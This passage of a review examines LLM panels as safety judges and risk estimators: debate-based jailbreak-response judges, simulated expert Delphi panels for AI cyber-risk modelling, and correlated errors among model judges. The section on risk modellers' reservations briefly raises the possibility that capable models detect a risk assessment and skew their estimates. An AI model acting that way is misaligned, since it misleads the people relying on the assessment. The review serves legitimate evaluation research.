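The full RADAR system made about a quarter as many errors as the best single evaluator. It missed 1.5% of the explicit risks and 6.5% of the implicit ones, while DeepSeek-R1 alone missed 18.2% and 19.7%. Overall accuracy can hide such misses here. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 89.6% of all the cases even though it caught only 69.6% of the explicit risks and 43.5% of the implicit ones, which is possible only if no more than about a third of the cases were unsafe.

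Debate without roles raised the four models' accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points over independent voting, or about six cases. A gap this small could easily be chance, although Chen and colleagues write that the version without debate performs "significantly worse" than both others. Accuracy rose another 4.8 points when the models were given roles, but that version also replaced the vote with an arbiter and the shared prompt with specialised ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

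The judges' instructions may matter most. The general-purpose models that served as single judges, and the four independent voters, received a short prompt asking whether a reply in a conversation was safe. RADAR's instructions stated that the judges were looking at an attempted attack, that a successful defence means not complying with it, and which rules applied. Chen and colleagues found that the single evaluators often went wrong on responses that were irrelevant to the request but didn't explicitly refuse it. Whether such a response counts as unsafe depends on the definition, and RADAR's judges received more of that definition. The comparison lacks a single judge with RADAR's instructions.

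The baselines also did not have the same computing power as RADAR. A single judge made one call, while RADAR could make ten, with three in each of three rounds and one for the arbiter. A fairer baseline would give one model ten attempts, or the four voters ten votes.

The headline result, a 28.87% improvement over the strongest baseline, comes from one public dataset, DiaSafety. RADAR scored 79.0% there, and ShieldLM, a specialised safety classifier, scored 61.3%. The 28.87% is the difference of 17.7 percentage points divided by 61.3. RADAR's lead was 7.2 points on the 800 hard cases, and 4.7 and 13.3 points on the other two public datasets.

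Even the DiaSafety result is odd. Half the responses in that test were safe and half unsafe, so guessing would score 50%. RADAR's four models scored between 48.0% and 57.0% on their own, yet the panel beat the best of them by 22 points. Either the models judge far better together than alone, or the panel was answering a different question. The change of instructions makes the second explanation plausible.

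The test of self-evaluation has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues had each of the four chatbots judge its own responses, then compared its miss rate with RADAR's on the same responses. The chatbots' miss rates were higher by at least 11.4%, which the researchers take as confirmation that models are lenient towards themselves. But the single judges were less accurate than RADAR in general, so they would probably miss more even without such leniency.

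A better check is to compare each model's accuracy on its own responses with the other panel members' accuracy on the same responses. GPT-5 judged 76.0% of its own responses correctly, while the other three judged between 81.0% and 85.5% of them correctly. Grok-3 was also the least accurate of the four on its own responses, but Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were not the least accurate on theirs. The pattern therefore holds for two of the four models, and it concerns overall accuracy, not just misses. RADAR does not remove the conflict of interest either, because all four chatbots under test are also on the panel.

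Finally, Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about the best number of rounds. They used three and called that optimal, but accuracy peaked at four in their experiment on the number of rounds. They ran that experiment on the same 800 cases as the main test, so any setting chosen from it would look slightly better on those cases than on new ones. Adding more auditors and detectors made little difference, and accuracy dipped slightly with three of each.

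### A debate between small models

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, by Lin, Shen and colleagues, offers cleaner evidence that the exchange itself can help. Its critic, defender and arbiter all run on the same small model, so differences between models can't explain the result. The test set is also much larger, with 11,100 responses that people scored for safety. The responses cover 100 harmful goals, 12 methods of attack (including simply stating the goal) and 11 chatbot configurations.

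The system first screens out obvious refusals so that it doesn't debate them. It then picks the five aspects of safety most relevant to the case and removes text that an attacker may have added as a distraction. The critic and the defender argue about those five aspects, which helps small models stay on the subject, though it may make them overlook a harm outside the list. The debate stops early if both sides agree on the level of risk or if a new argument largely repeats an old one. The arbiter then gives its score.

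With Qwen3-14B in all three roles, the system reached a kappa of 0.733 against the human labels. GPT-4o, working alone, reached 0.759 at more than twice the cost. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of rounds:

| Debate rounds | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
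| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the improvement. The small decline after the third may be noise, but there is no sign that more than three rounds help. The choice of five aspects mattered much less than the debate, since the three-round system still reached 0.724 without that choice.

This effect is much larger than the 0.8 points that debate without roles added in RADAR. The difference in design may explain why. In the role-free version of RADAR, four models debated from the same generic prompt, and none was assigned to look for what they had all missed. Lin and colleagues' critic has to build a case against every response that reaches the debate, and their defender has to answer it, so the arbiter receives both sides even when the model's first impression would have been one-sided.

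The debate again used more computing power than the version without it. Running the version without debate three times and taking a vote would cost less than a three-round debate, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. The debate system did beat JailJudge, an earlier method that also uses several models, by 0.18 in kappa at a slightly lower cost, so extra calls alone do not guarantee the gain.

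The human labels used in the comparison with GPT-4o may slightly favour it, in which case the small models came even closer to matching it than the figures suggest. A response went to two more human annotators if the first annotator's score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points on the ten-point scale. This is a sensible way to escalate, and the additional annotators could not see the models' scores. But a mistake by the first annotator was less likely to be reviewed if GPT-4o had made the same mistake. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, so matching it is a modest standard for a safety judge.

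### Advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system modelled on a courtroom. The system picks the better of two answers to a question, so it measures preference, not safety. Advocates argue for each answer and are told to be persuasive rather than impartial. A judge scores their arguments on six criteria, such as accuracy and relevance, and gives feedback. Jurors with personas such as "a retired professor of ethics" then read the anonymised transcript and vote without conferring, and the judge's scores break any tie.

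D3 has two versions. In the one that uses less compute, three advocates for each answer write their arguments at the same time, and the judge scores the combined case once. In the other, one advocate for each answer debates for up to five rounds, with feedback from the judge between rounds. The debate ends early when the gap between the two sides' scores stops changing or when it reaches a token limit.

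This way of limiting computation appears to work. Of 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round, and early stopping used 40% fewer tokens than five fixed rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues forced debates to continue, the verdict changed in only 6% of cases. A stable gap between the answers is weaker evidence that the question is settled, though, because some of the gap may come from one of the judge's prompts, which includes an instruction to give feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds".

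On MT-Bench, the single judge agreed with people 72.5% of the time, ChatEval 78.2%, the one-round version of D3 85.1% and the multi-round version 86.3%. GPT-4 Turbo played every role. The one-round version used 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge. Harrasse and colleagues report a ratio of 4.65 for the multi-round version, but their table lists 4,650 tokens against 850, which is about 5.5 times as many. The multi-round version therefore gained 1.2 percentage points of agreement over the one-round version and used about 50% more tokens.

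Most of D3's gain seems to come from counting more votes. Going from one juror to five, without personas, raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.3%, and adding personas raised it to 85.1%. The choice of personas hardly mattered, since random sets of five did almost as well as the ones the researchers picked. The experiment does not isolate a benefit from the advocates. A single judge that saw no debate also scored 72.5%, so either the lone juror read the advocates' arguments and was no more accurate for it, or it did not read them and the step from one juror to five also includes the effect of adding the debate.

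The improvement also depends on the model. In a test on 100 questions with Llama-3-70B in every role, the cheaper version of D3 beat a single judge by 5.6 points instead of 12.6, and its lead over ChatEval shrank from 6.9 points to 0.8. Harrasse and colleagues cite earlier benchmarking in which debate among copies of one model rarely beat simpler methods.

D3 preserves the reasons that a plain vote loses. In a sample of 500 written explanations from jurors, 94% referred explicitly to something in the debate. Harrasse and colleagues also examined 50 disagreements between jurors and could identify the point at issue in 48 of them, such as whether to put safety or helpfulness first. A person reviewing a split verdict can use that information to decide which juror applied the right standard.

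## The case for model panels that estimate the size of a risk

Judges can settle by debate whether a reply was unsafe, but some assessments require an estimate of the size of a risk. For example, a regulator may want to know how much more damage ransomware gangs would do each year if they had a certain AI system. Nobody can look up the answer or measure it in an experiment, so risk analysts ask experts for estimates and combine them. Some researchers now put the same questions to panels of language models.

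### The Delphi method and its IDEA variant

The usual way to collect such estimates is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate with reasons, without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main disagreements and the arguments behind unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to sway the others.

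The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant with two rounds of estimates. The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then estimate again. Each best guess comes with a range and a confidence level. The organisers combine the second set of estimates using a formula such as the mean or median, with no arbiter, so the experts don't have to agree.

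### Why a risk model needs so many estimates

In a study led by the organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the expected yearly damage from each into factors:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

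The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps, because the attacker has to complete them all, such as breaking in, moving through the network and encrypting files. If an attack has five steps, and each succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time.

AI could change any of these factors, and a more capable system could change them more. The researchers therefore asked experts to estimate each factor at five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest security task the AI can solve. Their model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then reconsider them in a second round. All nine models together require thousands of estimates.

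One critic doubts that splitting the question up helps. Commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post in which SaferAI explains the method, the critic guessed that experts would estimate the yearly damage more accurately if asked for it directly, because they could allow for effects that the formula leaves out. For instance, attackers may multiply once an attack proves profitable, and defenders may spend more as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario. It had not compared the two approaches. Model panels make it affordable to ask many narrow questions, but they can't correct for important effects that the formula omits.

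### What model panels offer

Estimates from human experts are slow and expensive to collect. According to SaferAI's post, eliciting the estimates for one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, and the researchers had to approach 43 security experts to recruit nine. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from that scenario to five simulated experts over two rounds. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

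At these prices, analysts can repeat an assessment whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a 2019 expert panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added measurements made after the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's median projections fell by 11 to 28%. The projections clearly respond to evidence, but this experiment can't show whether they fell by the right amount. The new measurements covered only a few years and differed from the earlier trend by a fraction of a millimetre, yet the projection for 2300 under strong warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

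A model panel also leaves a detailed record, with written reasons for every estimate. An analyst can remove one piece of evidence and rerun the panel to see how much it changed the estimate. Human experts asked to do this would remember their earlier answers, which could influence their new ones.

### Nine experts and five personas

Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the small-business ransomware model. The nine human experts followed the IDEA protocol, and skilled forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. The simulated experts were five personas with different security backgrounds, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each persona analysed the capabilities an AI would need to solve a given task, proposed a range, considered what that range implied and then gave its final estimate.

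The simulated experts never saw one another's answers. The researchers used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. The study therefore compares people who had talked to one another with a pool of separate model answers, and it does not test discussion among models.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Both groups worked from the same baseline figures for attacks without AI, which would have kept their answers fairly close in any case. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

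Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied together. If a panel put each of three factors at half the human figure, its estimate of total damage would be one eighth of the human estimate. In the full ransomware model, the human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

The lower figures may still be right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* links them to the simulated experts' doubt that an AI able to solve every hacking-competition puzzle in the Cybench benchmark would be equally useful in a real attack. That doubt is reasonable, and SaferAI has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents.

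Other answers are harder to defend. The simulated experts sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues note that their difficulty ranking may be partly to blame. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

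### What the smaller spread may mean

The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. They may have had good reason to agree, or, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, five personas running on one model may be too alike. A difference in how the two groups expressed uncertainty supports the second explanation. The human experts' estimates of total risk allowed more for extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has observed such a system, while the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

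Narrow ranges can also distort the estimate itself. For quantities, the researchers fit a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose that, without AI, a successful attack most likely causes $0.5 million in damage but could cause anything from $0.1 million to $5 million. The mean is (0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5) / 6, or about $1.18 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $0.6 million, but gives a range of only $0.4 million to $0.8 million. The mean falls to $0.6 million, about half what it was, even though the expert rated the attack as worse with AI.

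Murray and colleagues think this effect contributed to some odd results. In their models, the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The narrow ranges are not the whole explanation, because the simulated experts had also argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. There are no human estimates for these scenarios to compare against. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts to estimate the effects of AI, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

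### A test with known answers

*Scalable Delphi* includes a test with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz took the published scores of AI agents on three security benchmarks, hid one score at a time and asked five personas to predict it from the others. For Cybench, for example, the panel saw descriptions and scores for 19 agents and predicted the score of the twentieth.

With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when predicting the mean of the other agents' scores. The models were off by 13 to 19 points on average when they had to state the Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, so they were not just remembering published results.

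The panels' task was somewhat easier than the correlations suggest. In BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, agents are much better at fixing flaws than at finding them, so predicting the average score for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels' correlation was at least 0.95 overall, but about 0.71 within a single type of task.

A bigger limitation is that each panel answered only once, without feedback, so the result supports pooling first estimates but does not test the revision that defines a Delphi study. Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with simple averages of the known scores, and that comparison does not show that five personas predict better than one.

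The panel members' stated ranges were much less trustworthy than their best guesses. The true score fell inside the range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports a similar problem with intervals that do have a stated confidence. On questions that call for rough estimates, the models' intervals tended to contain the truth much less often than the stated confidence implied, even as that confidence rose. A statistical correction can widen the intervals, but it needs similar questions with known answers, which are scarce for the quantities in a risk model.

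### Agreement with human panels depends on the model

Lorenz and Fritz then reproduced three human studies, this time with two rounds. One of them was the SaferAI-led ransomware study, from which they also adapted their personas. (Fritz is an author of both papers.) The new panels matched the human experts well on probabilities. The table gives the median second-round estimates for two quantities, assuming an AI that can solve the hardest task:

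| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough total of 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The low estimates in the SaferAI-led study therefore do not reflect a general tendency of language models, since Opus 4.1's estimate was far higher than the human experts'. The written reasons do not explain the gap, because both panels named similar limits on the growth of ransomware, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, yet their estimates were very different.

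The human studies are an uncertain standard too, because a model panel could match one group of experts closely and still be far from another. In one study, two panels of security experts estimated the probability that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the panel that gave the higher figures, and Opus 4.1's were within 12.8 points.

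In the sea-level study, both model panels estimated about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, but the human median was 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

### How mediation removes disagreement

In the two-round version, a language model called the *mediator* summarises the first-round estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. Unlike an arbiter, it does not choose an answer. The panel members read the summary and may then revise their estimates.

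Lorenz and Fritz measured two kinds of disagreement on the ransomware questions. They compared different personas running on the same model, and the same persona running on different models:

| Difference between | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Personas on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Models with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model mattered twice as much as changing the persona before mediation, and about nine times as much afterwards. An analyst who ran a single panel would see five expert personas agree almost perfectly, although another model would have given a noticeably different answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread.

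The difference between models may have persisted partly because of the experiment's design. Each panel ran on one model and received feedback only about its own members' estimates, so GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 never received each other's estimates. Their estimates might also have converged in a mixed panel. Analysts who want to use disagreement between models as a warning should record it before the models exchange estimates.

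Personas also had little effect when Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters". The panel averages changed by only 2 to 3 points, so job titles and backgrounds in a prompt are a weak substitute for the varied knowledge of a human panel.

Human experts also move towards the group. On the researchers' measure, the spread within a panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1. That is a drop of about 60% for Opus, compared with 25% for the human experts and 20% for GPT-5.1, which had little disagreement to begin with, although Lorenz and Fritz call the drops similar.

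### The ransom that most of the panel misread

One ransomware question shows how revision can make an estimate worse. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay the ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. The experts had to estimate how AI would change the ransom. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel instead started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, the average over all successful attacks whether or not the victim paid. The mistake was understandable because the wording was ambiguous.

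On the Opus 4.1 panel, one persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. The other four answered between $170,000 and $180,000. The mediator reported the mean, $254,000, and said that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That persona then cut its answer to $275,000 because it was "an outlier on the high side". If the other four kept their answers, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from $405,000 to $105,000, but the mean fell to $194,000, even further from the intended starting point. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona with the intended reading kept its answer and correctly suspected that the others had understood the question differently.

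Comparing the two models would not have exposed the mistake, because most members of both panels had made it. The panels' first-round medians were $180,000 and $175,000. The best clue was the lone high estimate in each first round, which is not visible in a final average.

The record did help the researchers find the cause, though the written reasons alone would not have been enough. GPT-5.1's written reasons included the multiplication by 30%, but Opus 4.1's contained only vague remarks about modest increases, and its mistake was visible only in its intermediate reasoning. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran the panels again, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Correcting a human panel's misunderstanding would have been much more expensive.

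### Does revision improve the numbers?

The best evidence on revision comes from forecasts that people can check against outcomes. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Models in groups of three each made a separate forecast, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then updated their own once, much as in a second Delphi round.

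When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same information, revision reduced their log loss by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. Log loss is a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after revision, although the decline may be chance. The improvement in mixed groups is also uncertain, because its p-value was 0.017 and a strict correction for the study's four main tests would require 0.0125.

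A later experiment found a similar pattern in numerical estimates. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed photographs of a jar of plastic disks to small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model estimated the number of disks, and groups of three then discussed their answers in short messages until they agreed. The agreed answers had 16% less squared error than the average of each group's initial estimates. The typical error shrank from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, so the answers were still poor. Showing models each other's numbers without a discussion helped less, and groups of identical models did not improve with discussion. Deliberation also improved mixed groups' forecasts of 2026 World Cup results.

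Both experiments suggest that mixing models matters more than mixing personas, which may explain why a second round did not help the five Claude personas in the SaferAI-led study. But using models from several developers does not guarantee varied forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. The best combinations used accurate models that made different errors.

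Panel members could also receive different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites work in which this prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions. Schneider and Schramm tried it and found no clear extra benefit, but the additional information in their study had not improved the models' first forecasts, so the models had little of value to share.

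### Reservations among risk modellers

Risk modellers are divided about simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 specialists. Some worried that the approach is new and has little empirical support. Others strongly wanted to test it, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Several of the researchers behind the SaferAI-led study also co-wrote this paper, so some of these reservations come from people who have used the method.

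One concern is that training data covers some situations better than others, which may bias a model's estimates towards the well-documented ones. Another is circularity, since the models estimating the risk resemble the systems being assessed. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might detect that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give skewed estimates. All the members of a panel could share that bias.

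Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate, even if it is as accurate as a human expert's. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour hybrid methods in which human experts oversee the models' estimates. The ransom question suggests that models could supply the thousands of routine estimates, while people check the wording, investigate outliers and answer a sample of the questions themselves.

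Some uses require more accurate estimates than others. A regulator who sets a limit on acceptable risk needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low, so panels whose ranges are too narrow are poorly suited to this use. Comparing safeguards requires less accuracy, because two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent more of it. Murray and colleagues consider their results useful for setting priorities in this way, but advise against basing decisions on the exact figures without further validation.

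## Whether the judges make the same mistakes

All the designs described so far work best when panel members make different mistakes. Sceptics doubt that this happens often enough. Developers train language models using much the same text and methods, so judges from different companies may misjudge the same cases, and a second opinion may add little.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys in the 1960s measures this repetition. Each judge is scored 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right. The correlation r between two judges' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of cases would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were unrelated, but on about 17% at r = 0.391.

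Now take k judges that are equally accurate and equally correlated. The share of them that is wrong varies from case to case, with this variance:

variance = (s² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here s² is the variance of one judge's scores. The sum of the k scores contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides the total by k². For n independent judges, the variance would be s² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would average out errors as well as the actual panel does:

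n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Every vote counts in full when r is 0, and the whole panel is worth one vote when r is 1. Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which here is 2.56, so even a hundred such judges would be worth only 2.52 votes.

### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets, three of which concern everyday inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely explanation of what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item in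 these three datasets, and their most common answer served as the reference label. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

To measure how much the correlation hurts the panel, Kohli simulated the same nine judges as independent voters. Each simulated judge confused one label with another as often as the real one did, with separate rates for items on which people largely agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. For each item, the simulation drew the nine votes independently and took the majority 10,000 times.

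| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall (percentage points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel did about as well as its best member on MNLI and worse than it everywhere else. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Removing a single judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine cases, though mostly by less than a percentage point.

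Part of the shortfall arises because some items are hard for everyone, not because the models think alike. Sorting items into three levels of difficulty controls for this only crudely. With ten levels, shared difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset, and a finer measure might explain more. People's errors overlap too. By the same formula, ten human answers drawn at random for each item would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Overall, the models supplied about half as many effective votes as a similar number of people would have. The cause of the overlap matters little to someone relying on the verdict, because voting can't correct a case that most of the judges get wrong.

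Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and making the output more random left the effective number on MNLI at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models share habits of reasoning that amplify their shared errors. This is a concern for panel designs that require written reasons, although the judges in this test could not read one another's reasons.

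Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without reference labels, closed 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires reference labels, never added more than 0.2 percentage points. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

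Kohli concludes from this that the problem is the correlation between the votes, not the method of combining them. The table only partly supports that. Relying on the best judge alone is also a way of combining the votes, with all the weight on one, and it would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI. The tested methods therefore didn't use all the information in the votes.

### Choosing one judge per family

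Limiting the panel to one model per developer did not raise the effective number of judges in Kohli's test. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for seven-judge panels drawn from all nine judges.

Model family was a poor predictor of which judges made the same errors. The two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for all other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family removed Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini, two of the three judges that contributed most to the panel's variety. The remaining seven were stronger on average but tended to fail on the same hard items.

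Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel, mostly 2026 models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same three inference datasets. Errors were barely more varied in nine-judge panels with no two models from one family than in panels picked at random. Choosing judges by their errors worked better. Li and colleagues could always replace one or two of the five or seven most accurate judges in a way that made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. When they aimed for the most variety, the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the small gains in accuracy may not carry over to new items.

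### Whether errors converge as models improve

If better models also make more similar mistakes, panels will lose value over time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing.

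Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. Agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, and about 2.2 points higher when both models came from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models by comparing answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

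Their measure does not work for a yes-or-no safety label, because two judges that are both wrong about the label always give the same answer. The relevant measure for safety panels is how often the judges are wrong on the same cases, which Kish's formula takes into account.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models while correcting for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. If two independent models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they will agree on 65.3%. If two models with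 that accuracy agree on 80% instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its top answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models were more similar to each other. In a separate test, nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

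Both studies compare weaker and stronger models at a single point in time rather than following the field from year to year. Some of the similarity may also come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error.

The two judge panels allow a rough comparison over time. Li and colleagues report 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes from 32 judges on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Solving Kish's formula for r gives the average correlations:

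| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| The 32 newer judges | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The newer panel's errors overlap more than the older panel's on every dataset. Its 32 members include several generations of the same models, but only about 8% of its pairs of models come from the same family, compared with 6% in the older panel, so shared families can't explain much of the increase. The sceptics' case therefore doesn't depend on outdated models, at least on these tasks.

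### What supporters can reply

A panel that is less accurate than its best member may still be the sensible choice, because nobody knows which member is best without reference labels. The best judge on one task can be the worst on another. In the 32-judge study, Grok 4.6 was the most accurate model on AlphaNLI, at 93.5%, and the least accurate on MNLI, at 59.7%. An evaluator who picked it for its AlphaNLI score would have done much worse on MNLI than the panel, which scored 68.6%. The nine-judge panel beat its average member by about 4.5 percentage points on MNLI, and the 32-judge panel beat its average member by 2.4 to 5.3 points across the three datasets.

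Supporters can also object that the inference datasets are unlike a risk assessment, because an "error" there means any answer other than the most common human one. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen that answer. But ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

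Verdicts on computer code can be checked more objectively. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct and checked their verdicts by running the programs' test suites. The panel was worth only 2.61 independent votes. It was right 82.4% of the time, while its best member was right 87.2%.

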